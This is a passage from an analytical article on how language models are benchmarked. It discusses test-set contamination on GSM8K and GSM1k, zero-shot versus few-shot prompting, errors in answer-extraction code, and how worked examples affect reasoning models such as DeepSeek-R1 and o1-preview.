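Later researchers have been cautious about what the gaps prove. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that the results support a concern about exposure to GSM8K, but notes that they don't rule out every explanation other than contamination or guarantee that GSM1k was new to every model. *Excess Separability* lists the main alternatives: the match was imperfect, GSM1k is harder in some way nobody measured, or models had adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its problems. It proposes checking how well superficial features alone distinguish the two benchmarks before looking inside a model for signs of memorisation. A program might find differences that the 19 people in the odd-one-out test missed.

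A study of another GSM8K variant, GSM-Symbolic, shows that such concerns can matter in practice. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with names and numbers changed. Its creators reported lower scores on the new versions across 25 models and saw this as a sign of limited reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of those models using a statistical method that accounts for the dependence between versions of the same question, and found a significant change in only eight.

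They then kept the same eight exemplar problems but rewrote the solutions in four ways, two in plain language and two as Python code. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of the four. Llama-3-8B, one of the five, had also lost most of its GSM1k gap when Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt. Phi-2, which had kept part of its GSM1k gap, still did significantly worse on the new versions with both plain-language prompts. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect, especially with only 100 original questions. But in both studies, how the exemplar solutions were written affected which models appeared to depend on GSM8K's exact questions.

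Długosz and colleagues also found that the GSM-Symbolic questions had larger numbers than the originals. After they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. GSM1k's creators matched the size of the final answers, but they don't report matching the numbers in the questions, so a similar difference could have contributed to some of the gaps they found.

Scale AI initially kept GSM1k private, apart from 50 sample problems, so that developers couldn't train on it. It promised to release the full set once three open models from different lineages reached 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. On the company's leaderboard, where people read the answers, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the only open model to pass 95% before Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. The test set is now public on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, and its file history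 goes back to about March 2025, a few months before the deadline.

The release lets other researchers check how well the two benchmarks match and rerun the comparison with their own prompts, including zero-shot ones. It also means that developers may have trained later models on GSM1k, deliberately or not. For those models, similar scores on the two benchmarks could mean that the models have memorised both or neither.

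## OpenAI's simple-evals and the case for zero-shot prompts

Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores could change depending on which eight problems they put in the prompt. OpenAI used zero-shot prompts, which have no examples to choose, for almost every benchmark in *simple-evals*. It published this small library of evaluation code to be open about how it measured its models' accuracy.

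### OpenAI's prompts

OpenAI explains its choice of prompts in the library's introduction. Benchmark scores are sensitive to the prompt, and recent papers and libraries use very different ones. Some put solved examples before the question, and others give the model a role, such as "You are an expert software programmer". OpenAI regards both practices as left over from testing base models and models that were worse at following instructions. It prefers zero-shot, chain-of-thought prompts with simple instructions, like "Solve the following multiple choice problem", because it believes they better reflect how a model performs in realistic use.

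A prompt in this style might look like this invented one:

```
Solve the following multiple choice problem. Think step by step,
then write "Answer:" and one letter on the last line.

Lena walks 3 km north and then 4 km east. How far is she from
where she started?
A) 1 km   B) 5 km   C) 7 km   D) 12 km
```

The first sentence states the task, and the second is an instruction to reason and to give the answer in a set form. Examples in the prompt would have shown the model the same things.

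OpenAI reports results on seven benchmarks and labels only one, DROP, as few-shot. In DROP, the model reads a paragraph and answers a question about it that may require counting or arithmetic. OpenAI used three exemplars and doesn't explain why. Three seems to be a convention for this benchmark, since it is also the default in Inspect Evals' *DROP*, part of a UK government collection of evaluations, and in EvalScope, another evaluation framework.

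The scoring method may be one reason to keep the examples. DROP uses an F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer and deducts credit for extra ones. If the reference is "12 yards" and the model writes "The longest pass was 12 yards", the model loses credit even though its answer is correct. Three examples with bare answers could therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading.

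The DROP scores look odd even with examples in the prompt. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its series, scored 82.2 and the full GPT-4.1 scored 79.4, even though the full model led by 10 points on MMLU. OpenAI's o3 scored 80.6 at its standard setting and 89.8 when it reasoned for longer. Differences in how the models phrase their answers could produce this pattern, but OpenAI published no zero-shot DROP scores, so we can't tell how much the examples helped any of the models. OpenAI considered DROP saturated for its newer models and reported the scores only for completeness.

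The library made OpenAI's scores easier to compare with each other than with those of other companies. OpenAI copied its rivals' published results into the same table and listed their prompts as "unknown". Gemini Ultra's result on MMLU, 83.7%, matches the score Google had reported with five examples in the prompt. Readers would therefore have compared a few-shot score for Gemini with zero-shot scores for GPT-4o, much as Google's launch page had set two different methods side by side.

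In July 2025, OpenAI stopped updating *simple-evals* for new models and results. It kept reference code available for three newer benchmarks, including SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers. By then, the use of zero-shot prompts no longer depended on the library. Lambert describes few-shot prompts for instruction-tuned models as very rare today.

### The reasons for leaving out examples

OpenAI's main argument is that zero-shot prompts are closer to real use. Someone who asks a chatbot to solve a problem seldom solves three similar problems for it first, so a few-shot score describes a situation that most users never create. The argument is reasonable, but the usual zero-shot prompt is not very natural either. Lambert reproduces the MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024. It twice instructs the model to finish with the exact phrase "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter. According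 to Epoch AI, the standard prompt for SimpleBench, a test of common sense with trick questions, calls the model "an expert at reasoning", asks it to think step by step and prescribes the wording of the last line. That prompt contains no examples, but it does assign the kind of role that OpenAI also wanted to drop.

Another reason to use zero-shot prompts is that a few-shot score depends on which examples the evaluator picks and how they are ordered. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the same examples changed some models' accuracy by up to 30%. A zero-shot prompt removes this source of variation, although the wording of the instruction still affects the score, as Kojima and colleagues showed with their primers. But an instruction is only one or two sentences long, so it is easy to publish, reuse and vary.

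Zero-shot prompts are also shorter and therefore cheaper to run. EvalScope's DROP prompts average 5,454 characters, and the shortest has 4,638, so the three worked examples probably take up most of the text. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses far longer few-shot prompts, with 100, 200 or 300 examples, all sampled from the dataset under test.

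That last practice suggests a reason for zero-shot prompts that OpenAI doesn't mention, which is that exemplars can contaminate the prompt. Alzahrani and colleagues had shown that some models readily copy an answer from an exemplar, and when the exemplars come from the benchmark, one of them can be a near-duplicate of the test question. A zero-shot prompt avoids this problem because it has no exemplars.

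However, a zero-shot prompt does not correct for test items that are already in the training data. All of Singh's prompts in *LeakScale* were zero-shot, and the models still did better on tasks whose answers they had seen in training. Leaving out the examples may increase a contaminated model's advantage, as it did for the hypothetical Model A in the first section.

### Correcting the GSM8K scores

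If exemplars still helped models reason, choosing zero-shot prompts for their realism would understate what models can do. Cheng and colleagues tested for this effect on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. They used instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, along with two older ones, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B.

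Every prompt in the study, with or without exemplars, asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box. The study therefore compares an instruction alone with the same instruction plus exemplars. It doesn't show how well exemplars would work without an instruction.

The first results favoured exemplars on GSM8K, but the cause was the extraction fault described in the first section, where the program reads the last number instead of the boxed one. The researchers found this fault in two widely used evaluation frameworks, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct. It caused fewer scoring errors when the prompt included exemplars, because each exemplar ended with the answer and the models tended to copy that ending.

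In that first comparison, the researchers corrected only the zero-shot scores, so some correct few-shot answers probably still counted as wrong. Their later experiments provide stronger evidence because they scored every prompt with the corrected program.

Before that, they used the old program to find out which parts of an exemplar had helped. They masked more and more of the text in the eight exemplars that Wei and colleagues had written for GSM8K.

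| Version of the exemplars | Question | Reasoning | "So the answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question masked | masked | kept | kept |
| Question and reasoning masked | masked | masked | kept |
| Everything masked | masked | masked | masked |

Accuracy fell from each row to the next. With everything masked, it was about the same as the uncorrected zero-shot level, but the closing phrase helped somewhat even without the reasoning before it. We would expect this if the exemplars mainly showed the models how to end a solution, since the old program penalised answers in the wrong place.

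### Better examples and scrambled ones

To test whether the eight exemplars might have been poorly chosen, Cheng and colleagues drew eight from each benchmark's training set using seven selection methods. These included choosing at random, choosing the problems most similar to the test question, and favoring problems with long solutions. The stronger models usually scored about the same as with the zero-shot prompt, or worse. Changing the number of exemplars produced a few exceptions on GSM8K, but the gains were only about 0.2 points, or three questions. On MATH, nearly every few-shot prompt did worse than the instruction alone.

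Adding eight exemplars to the prompt changed which GSM8K problems Llama 3.1 8B solved but barely changed how many. The model got 183 problems wrong with the zero-shot prompt and 182 with the exemplars, but it missed only 91 problems both times. It always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the difference. Other small changes to the prompt might have the same effect, which is a reason not to read much into a gain of a few questions.

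The researchers also replaced the usual short solutions in the exemplars with better ones from Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, or from DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of thought. They tested these exemplars on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The new exemplars generally did better than the ordinary ones, and with six from Qwen2.5-Max, the largest model beat its zero-shot score on MATH. In most settings, though, the zero-shot prompt still did as well or nearly as well. The exemplars from DeepSeek-R1 did not get the models to check their own work as DeepSeek-R1 does.

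In a further test, they damaged the solutions in the exemplars but kept the questions and the instruction. One version replaced half the words with "XXX", another shuffled all the words, and a third replaced every word. Most of these changes had little effect on accuracy. If the model were learning how to reason from the solutions, its accuracy should have dropped noticeably when the words were shuffled.

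Cheng and colleagues concluded that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. They supported this with maps of attention, the weights that determine how much each word in the input influences the next word of the output. On a randomly chosen GSM8K question, Qwen2.5-7B gave little weight to the exemplars and much more to the question and instruction. The maps are weak evidence by themselves, because small weights on hundreds of words can add up. The overlap in Llama 3.1 8B's errors also suggests that "ignore" is too strong, at least for that model.

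Weaker models, by contrast, improved substantially with exemplars. LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 all did so under the corrected scoring, so better extraction can't explain their gains. The exemplars seem to have supplied steps that these models couldn't produce on their own. Size alone didn't determine which models benefited, since Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without exemplars despite having less than a quarter as many parameters as the older Qwen-7B.

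The idea that exemplars mostly convey format goes back at least to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, in which Min and colleagues experimented with random labels, but only on classification tasks. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result for mathematics, but only in models that could already solve the problems.

Their explanation is that recent models have trained on so much worked reasoning that they no longer need examples of it in the prompt. This is plausible, but it makes the result harder to interpret as evidence of ability. Training on thousands of problems like those in GSM8K and MATH is task contamination in Li and Flanigan's sense, and it would also leave exemplars with little to add. The study didn't examine any training data, so it can't distinguish a model that reasons well in general from one trained on these two kinds of problem. Most of its strong models belong to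 the Qwen2.5 series, whose exposure to MATH problems is discussed in a later section.

### A zero-shot gain that disappeared

A method that looks useful with a zero-shot prompt may add nothing once the prompt has examples. *LogicDiff* (Aman, 2026) found this with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model. Such a model starts with an answer of all blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. By default, it first fills the blanks it is most confident about. Earlier research had found that this order leaves words such as "therefore" and "because" until late, after the model has filled in numbers that the reasoning should have determined.

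Aman left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict the logical role of each blank. A program then filled in the given facts, followed by connecting words, calculated values and the conclusion.

| Prompt and order of filling | GSM8K | Maximum length of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, default order | 22.0% | 256 tokens |
| Zero-shot, logical order | 60.7% | 256 tokens |
| Eight exemplars, default order | 70.0% | 512 tokens |
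| Eight exemplars, logical order | 70.0% | 512 tokens |

The new order raised accuracy by 38.7 points with the zero-shot prompt but made no difference with eight worked exemplars. Aman's explanation is that the exemplars already show the model how to order a solution, so outside help is unnecessary. Reporting only the zero-shot scores would have greatly overstated the method's usefulness to anyone who can put examples in the prompt.

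We don't know how much of the rise from 22% to 70% came from the exemplars, because the few-shot runs also allowed answers twice as long, and there was no zero-shot run at 512 tokens. The shorter limit can't explain all of the zero-shot baseline's failures, since the logical order reached 60.7% under the same limit. The paper also gives the few-shot baseline as about 78% in another table and doesn't report how many answers the scoring program failed to read.

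The "zero-shot" label can mislead here too, because information about the benchmark reached the model's answers without appearing in the prompt. The classifier had trained on the solutions to all 7,473 problems in GSM8K's training set. On MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, the same classifier added only 5.6 points. Aman attributes the smaller gain to those problems' more complicated structure, but the classifier's training on GSM8K could also have contributed.

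Still, the result suggests that Cheng and colleagues' conclusion may not apply to every recent model. LLaDA is instruction-tuned and about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, for which eight exemplars changed the score by one question. Whether a model needs examples may depend on how it generates text as well as how capable it is.

### Different models, different scoring programs

Dwivedi and Soni tested models on a task with short answers, unlike mathematics problems with long written solutions. They asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics and respond with only the topic name, after zero to eight exemplars. The scores below are macro-averaged F1, which is calculated for each topic from missed articles and false matches, then averaged over the topics. A perfect score is 1.

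| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first program | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
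| Llama 3.3 70B, second program | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were too small to be statistically significant with 200 articles. One example greatly improved the results of Llama 3.1 8B, which could probably identify the topics but didn't answer in the required form without an example. The other two Llama models did best with no examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B when both were given five examples, but far lower when they were given none.

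The last two rows cover the same model, with a different program reading its answers in each. Dwivedi and Soni report that after five exemplars, the first program failed to read 76% of the answers and the second failed to read 2%. They say this happened because the model had begun to write sentences instead of single labels, and the first program couldn't find the label in a sentence.

This explanation doesn't fit the code they published. The first program looks for a topic name anywhere in the output, so it would have found "World" in the sentence they quote as a failure. That sentence also seems too long for their 20-token limit on answers. The second program takes the first topic name it finds, so it could score an output incorrectly if the output mentions business before giving another topic as the answer. The drop in Llama 3.3 70B's score may therefore still be partly a scoring problem,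 although the researchers treat it as a real loss of accuracy.

The effect of the number of examples is also hard to separate from the effect of their content, because the researchers used only one set for each number. Llama 4 Scout's score rises and falls as the number increases, which could easily be due to the particular articles in each prompt. The researchers also limited answers to 20 tokens, too few for a model to write out its reasoning, so the study doesn't test the kind of prompt that OpenAI recommended.

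Zero-shot prompts did worse in another comparison on short answers. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested four models on three datasets in which the model judges whether one text follows from another or answers a question. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best score came from a prompt with at least one exemplar, and in seven it came from a prompt with 10 or 15. Comparing best scores somewhat favours exemplars, because the study tried many few-shot settings and a zero-shot prompt has no number of exemplars to vary. But if exemplars were useless for these tasks, we would expect the zero-shot prompt to win at least occasionally.

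A zero-shot prompt can also lower a score if the scoring program doesn't suit it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models on five versions of each prompt, including one with three exemplars and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, its scoring program relied mainly on the first character of the output. This works when the model replies "B", but a model that reasons first is more likely to start with "The" or "Let".

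On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, five models averaged 79.6% accuracy over the four prompts that asked for a direct answer. Their average fell to 14.2% with the step-by-step prompt, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers rescored the same outputs with a program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy was 75.5%. It was 80.8% when they asked each model to add a single letter after its reasoning. The reasoning had not reduced accuracy, but it had not helped much either, so an evaluator gains little from a step-by-step prompt on this benchmark and could get a much lower score.

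Scores could also differ widely across the other four prompts, including the one with exemplars. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores for four of the ten instruction-tuned models.

| Model | SST-2, film reviews | AG News, news topics | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.8 points | 61.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.4 points | 37.4 points | 4.6 points |
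| Mistral-7B | 50.0 points | 37.4 points | 10.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 91.6 points | 75.4 points | 56.8 points |

A gap of 91.6 points on SST-2 means the worst prompt scored below 9% on a task with two possible answers. As with GPT-3's 0.3% on the same dataset, the most likely reason is that the scoring program couldn't parse the answers. Larger models were not reliably more stable, though all ten had fewer than 8 billion parameters. Karmakar and Chatterjee don't report the effect of the exemplars separately, so their study shows how much the choice of prompt can matter, but not whether a few-shot prompt was the best or the worst of the four.

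These studies used different tasks and models from Cheng and colleagues', and their results don't contradict the finding that examples in the prompt add little to a strong model's mathematical reasoning. But they suggest that one zero-shot prompt may not treat all models equally. Two models with the same ability can get different scores if one follows a written format instruction and the other needs an example. Evaluators could expose much of this problem, whichever prompt they use, by publishing with each score the share of answers the grader couldn't read.

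### Base models still get examples

OpenAI's reasons for using zero-shot prompts apply to chat models. Base models have not learned to follow instructions, and few people use them as chatbots, so the realism and simplicity of a zero-shot instruction matter little. Developers test base models mainly to guide training. For instance, they may want to know whether more mathematical text would help, long before they have a model that can hold a conversation.

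*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this kind of testing in detail. Most of the benchmarks for its base models include examples in the prompt, and the number of examples follows older conventions.

| Benchmark | Exemplars |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8, written by people |
| MATH | 4, written by people |
| MMLU | 5 |
| HumanEval, a programming test | 3 |
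| LAMBADA | 0 |

The report doesn't give a reason for using exemplars. In his lecture, Lambert, who helped lead the project, gives the usual reason, which is that a base model needs a pattern to continue. Munjal and colleagues' results suggest that this is no longer true of every base model, but a developer also has to test small and half-trained models and compare new results with old ones.

Some evaluations use exemplars even though the model doesn't write an answer. *Olmo 3* compares small experimental models, and most ordinary benchmarks were too hard for them to show any progress. The paper instead measures the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, usually after five exemplars. The exemplars can't be there to help with extraction, because there is no written answer to extract. They probably make the score depend more on whether the model knows the answer and less on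 whether it can guess the expected answer format.

The practice has continued in 2026. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same benchmarks for a model with a different architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) puts five fixed examples before each question in MMLU and nine other tests, and takes the most probable continuation as the answer.

Few-shot scores for base models have the same weakness as GPT-4's score on GSM8K, because the model may have been trained on far more examples than the prompt contains. *Olmo 3* deliberately included mathematics and programming problems in a late stage of the base model's training. It kept such data out of the earlier, much longer stage, partly because the data "tends to have an outsized impact on evaluation results" and would have made the other training text harder to judge. The 32-billion-parameter base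 model had therefore already been trained on similar material when it scored 80.6% on GSM8K with eight exemplars.

They also searched the training text for the benchmark questions. Their program looks for short runs of words that a training document shares with a question, and it gives more weight to rare runs. A matching answer adds to the evidence, especially when the question is short or edited. A matching passage counts for little without the question, which fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 and reading comprehension. This search addresses test-set contamination but doesn't remove the practice problems.

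*Olmo 3* reports only one setting for each benchmark, so readers can't check whether its base models would score nearly as well without examples in the prompt. But the institute has released the training data, which is a better source of evidence because anyone can search it for both the tasks and the test questions.

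## DeepSeek-R1 and o1: reasoning models given examples

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for one. Two early ones are o1, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024, and R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Worked examples helped older models partly by getting them to reason, which these models do anyway. Both companies cautioned that examples in the prompt might lower their models' scores. If so, an evaluator who keeps an old few-shot prompt will underestimate a reasoning model, and the difference between its zero-shot and few-shot scores will be weak evidence for or against contamination.

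### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a base model using only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's outputs instead of giving it solutions to copy. Each training prompt contained one question and a short instruction to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part, but no solved examples.

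R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required format, and DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

```
advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Leaving aside the reward for format, if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely, however they reached the answer.

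R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. But the text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added further stages, including training on thousands of examples of more readable reasoning.

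DeepSeek left human-written solutions out of R1-Zero's training because it thought they might hold the model back. Such solutions often omit the steps where a person reflects on an approach or checks a result, and so do most few-shot examples. The solution to the invented bus problem in the first section, for instance, consists of two short calculations with no checking. A model that imitated it would lose the habits of reflection and checking it had developed through reinforcement learning.

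### DeepSeek's warning about few-shot prompts

In its list of R1's limitations, DeepSeek states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, with no examples. A version of the paper appeared in Nature later in 2025, and Nature Asia's press release also mentions that R1 is sensitive to prompts and needs careful prompt design.

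DeepSeek followed its own advice when it evaluated R1. It rewrote the few-shot prompts of three benchmarks as zero-shot because worked examples "may hurt the performance" of R1. The three were MMLU-Pro (the harder successor to MMLU), C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) and CLUE-WSC (Chinese pronoun puzzles). "May hurt" is weaker than "consistently degrades", and neither passage gives R1's scores with and without examples, so readers can't tell from them how large the loss was or how many benchmarks it affected.

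DeepSeek made an exception for DROP, a reading test that OpenAI had also left as few-shot in *simple-evals*. It used OpenAI's prompt with three examples, and R1 scored 92.2, the highest of the six models compared. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had built from the same base without R1's reasoning training, scored 91.6, and o1 scored 90.2. R1 might have scored higher without the examples, but they also show the short answer format that DROP's scoring rewards, which could outweigh any harm to the reasoning.

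DeepSeek dealt with contamination separately, by removing training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution. It removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this method can't catch paraphrases, and that benchmarks from before 2024 might therefore be contaminated.

### Five exemplars and o1-preview

The evidence for o1 is more detailed. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on several sets of medical exam questions. The team came from Microsoft and OpenAI, and some members had earlier developed Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method for GPT-4.

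Medprompt has three parts. For each test question, a program searches a pool of solved questions for the most similar ones and uses them as exemplars. GPT-4 writes worked solutions for them in advance, and the program discards any solution that reaches the wrong answer. Finally, the model answers the test question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Searching for similar questions can retrieve near-duplicates, a risk discussed in the second section, but the method raised GPT-4's scores considerably.

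The table shows results on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| Model | Prompt | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No exemplars | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | Five exemplars | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Medprompt | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | No exemplars | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot | about 88% |
| o1-preview | No exemplars | 96.0% |

Exemplars helped both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but five exemplars lowered o1-preview's performance, a drop Nori and colleagues describe as significant. They ran each prompt three times because o1-preview's output is partly random and users couldn't turn this off. Across all the medical benchmarks, the effects of few-shot prompts were inconsistent, and neutral or negative on average. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and majority voting over repeated attempts helped on every benchmark.

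High scores explain why exemplars brought no gain, but not why they lowered the score. At 96.0%, o1-preview missed only about 51 MedQA questions, and other researchers had found that a small but notable share of the questions have labelling errors, missing information or ambiguities. Exemplars could therefore add very little to the score, even if they were useful.

Contamination could have inflated the MedQA scores, so the team also built a test from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after o1-preview's training cutoff. With no examples in the prompt, o1-preview answered 98.2% of the test's 275 questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 92.7%. A high zero-shot score from o1-preview is therefore not enough by itself to show that the model had seen the questions.

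### Football matches with altered rules

Newly generated questions can show what examples in the prompt do when a model can't have memorised the answers. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to write commentaries for penalty shootouts in which each side takes five shots, and the model has to say who won. One set of rules is ordinary, and six others change something, such as giving a point for each miss or the win to the side with the lowest score. The task never requires more than counting to five for each side.

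The researchers tested 14 models with 100 prompts per set of rules, first with no examples and then with three solved matches under the same rules. The averages below are calculated from their detailed results. The researchers classed only the first two models in the table as reasoning models.

| Model | No exemplars, average | Three exemplars, average | Three exemplars, worst set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
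| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100% | 92.1% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra | 100% | 97.0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98.0% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.3% | 98.7% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 85.0% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73.7% | 35.3% | 7% |

R1-0528, an updated version of R1, made no mistakes in 700 zero-shot attempts and 55 in 700 few-shot attempts, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini, which are not reasoning models, lost more accuracy than R1-0528 did, while Qwen2.5-72B was hardly affected. The result is therefore consistent with DeepSeek's warning but doesn't show that the problem is specific to reasoning models.

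The comparison isn't entirely fair to the few-shot prompts, because Albright and colleagues drew all the few-shot questions from the half of the zero-shot prompts that the fewest models had answered correctly. This would lower the scores of models that had made mistakes without examples, but it is less likely to explain R1's result, since R1 had made none. R1's perfect zero-shot score also meant that its score with examples could only stay the same or fall.

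Some of the lost points may come from answers that couldn't be extracted for scoring. Models had to put their answer in curly brackets. With only three possible answers, guessing would be right about a third of the time. Gemma's 7% is far below that, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. R1 could have had the same problem to a lesser degree. The researchers didn't report extraction failures, and they say they aren't sure why few-shot prompts did worse.

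Whatever the cause, the result makes a small gain from exemplars less useful as a possible sign of contamination. R1 gained nothing from exemplars even on matches that a program had just generated. Reasoning models can therefore be expected to gain nothing from exemplars, or even do worse with them, with or without contamination.

### Results in both directions

In *DEEPSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of adding examples depended on the task. Their benchmark covers 12 Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Khmer and Javanese, and an appendix compares zero-shot prompts with prompts containing three examples. Scores on mathematics and science questions were notably worse with examples, while most models did better with them on question answering and summarisation.

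These exemplars contained answers without reasoning, while the zero-shot prompts for mathematics and science included an instruction to work step by step. Han and colleagues suggest that the exemplars led models to skip the reasoning and answer directly. The result is therefore evidence against using answer-only exemplars, but it doesn't show that exemplars with worked reasoning would also hurt performance.

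The three exemplars probably improve question-answering scores by showing the model that it should copy its answer from the passage, which the instruction alone had not made clear. Copying matters because the score depends on how many words match. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.8 on the English questions with a zero-shot prompt, compared with 87.9 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the researchers found that Luna often paraphrased the passage instead of copying from it.

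In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), worked examples with solutions taken from the datasets also significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. When a model wrote the solutions instead, the most advanced reasoning model in the study still scored below its zero-shot result. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples helped reasoning models only marginally.

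The study draws a practical conclusion about baselines, the results against which researchers compare a new method. If exemplars lower a reasoning model's score, a new method can seem to help only because its prompt omits them. Aman's LogicDiff results showed the opposite risk, since the method helped only when the prompt had no exemplars. A new method should therefore have to beat whichever prompt works better for the model.

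*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), published two months after R1's release, responds directly to DeepSeek's concern about examples in the prompt and reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that examples improve reasoning models and reduce overthinking, the tendency to reason for longer than a problem needs, which DeepSeek had itself observed in R1 on simple questions. DeepSeek's "consistently degrades" is therefore too strong as a general rule about reasoning models, even if it was true of R1 on the benchmarks DeepSeek tried.

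### Why exemplars might lower a score

The explanations that researchers have proposed make different predictions, and only some of them have had much of a test.

One explanation is that the model imitates the short solutions in the exemplars. *TEMPER* (2026) suggests this for ordinary instruction-tuned models, which averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with eight worked exemplars and 80.9% with a zero-shot instruction. If imitation were the whole problem, longer solutions in a model's own style should remove it. The model-written solutions in the *Soft Guidance* study come closest to testing this, and they didn't remove the problem for the most advanced model. Cheng and colleagues also found that ordinary models given exemplars didn't pick up R1's habit of checking its work. Both results suggest that imitation is weaker than this explanation requires.

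Nori and colleagues found that o1-preview tended to be more accurate when the prompt told it to reason for longer. But *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* reports that a model that overthinks could benefit from an example of a brief solution. The same examples might therefore help with easy problems and hurt with hard ones, which would explain some of the disagreement between studies.

Han and colleagues' explanation is that answer-only exemplars push a model into answering directly. They could easily have tested this by adding the reasoning to the same three exemplars and seeing whether the loss disappeared, but they don't report doing so. The explanation also can't account for the losses with worked exemplars.

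A third possibility is that the examples distract the model. Nori and colleagues thought that several similar questions in one prompt might have confused o1-preview, and noted that OpenAI's guide advised against giving the model too much retrieved material. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* describes a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Exemplars show the model how to proceed, but the model also has to adapt to their style, follow their format and combine their content with the question. If the model doesn't need the guidance, the exemplars only distract it.

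This account fits most of the results, but it is broad enough to fit almost any loss. A sharper test would give a reasoning model scrambled exemplars or unrelated text of the same length. Distraction would be the likely cause if any extra text lowered the score, but imitation would be more likely if only intact solutions did. Cheng and colleagues found that scrambled exemplars mostly had little effect, but they tested Qwen2.5 models, which did not have R1's training in long reasoning.

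Albright and colleagues guessed that the models were unfamiliar with the style of few-shot prompt used. This is plausible for R1, since R1-Zero, at least, was trained on prompts with a single question. The guess would be fairly easy to test by presenting the same exemplars as earlier turns of a conversation.

### Templates and instructions

A reasoning model's score can also depend on parts of the prompt other than the examples. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompt formats, none of which included examples.

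| Format | Instruction for mathematics problems | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | yes | yes |
| Template only | no | yes |
| Bare question | no | no |

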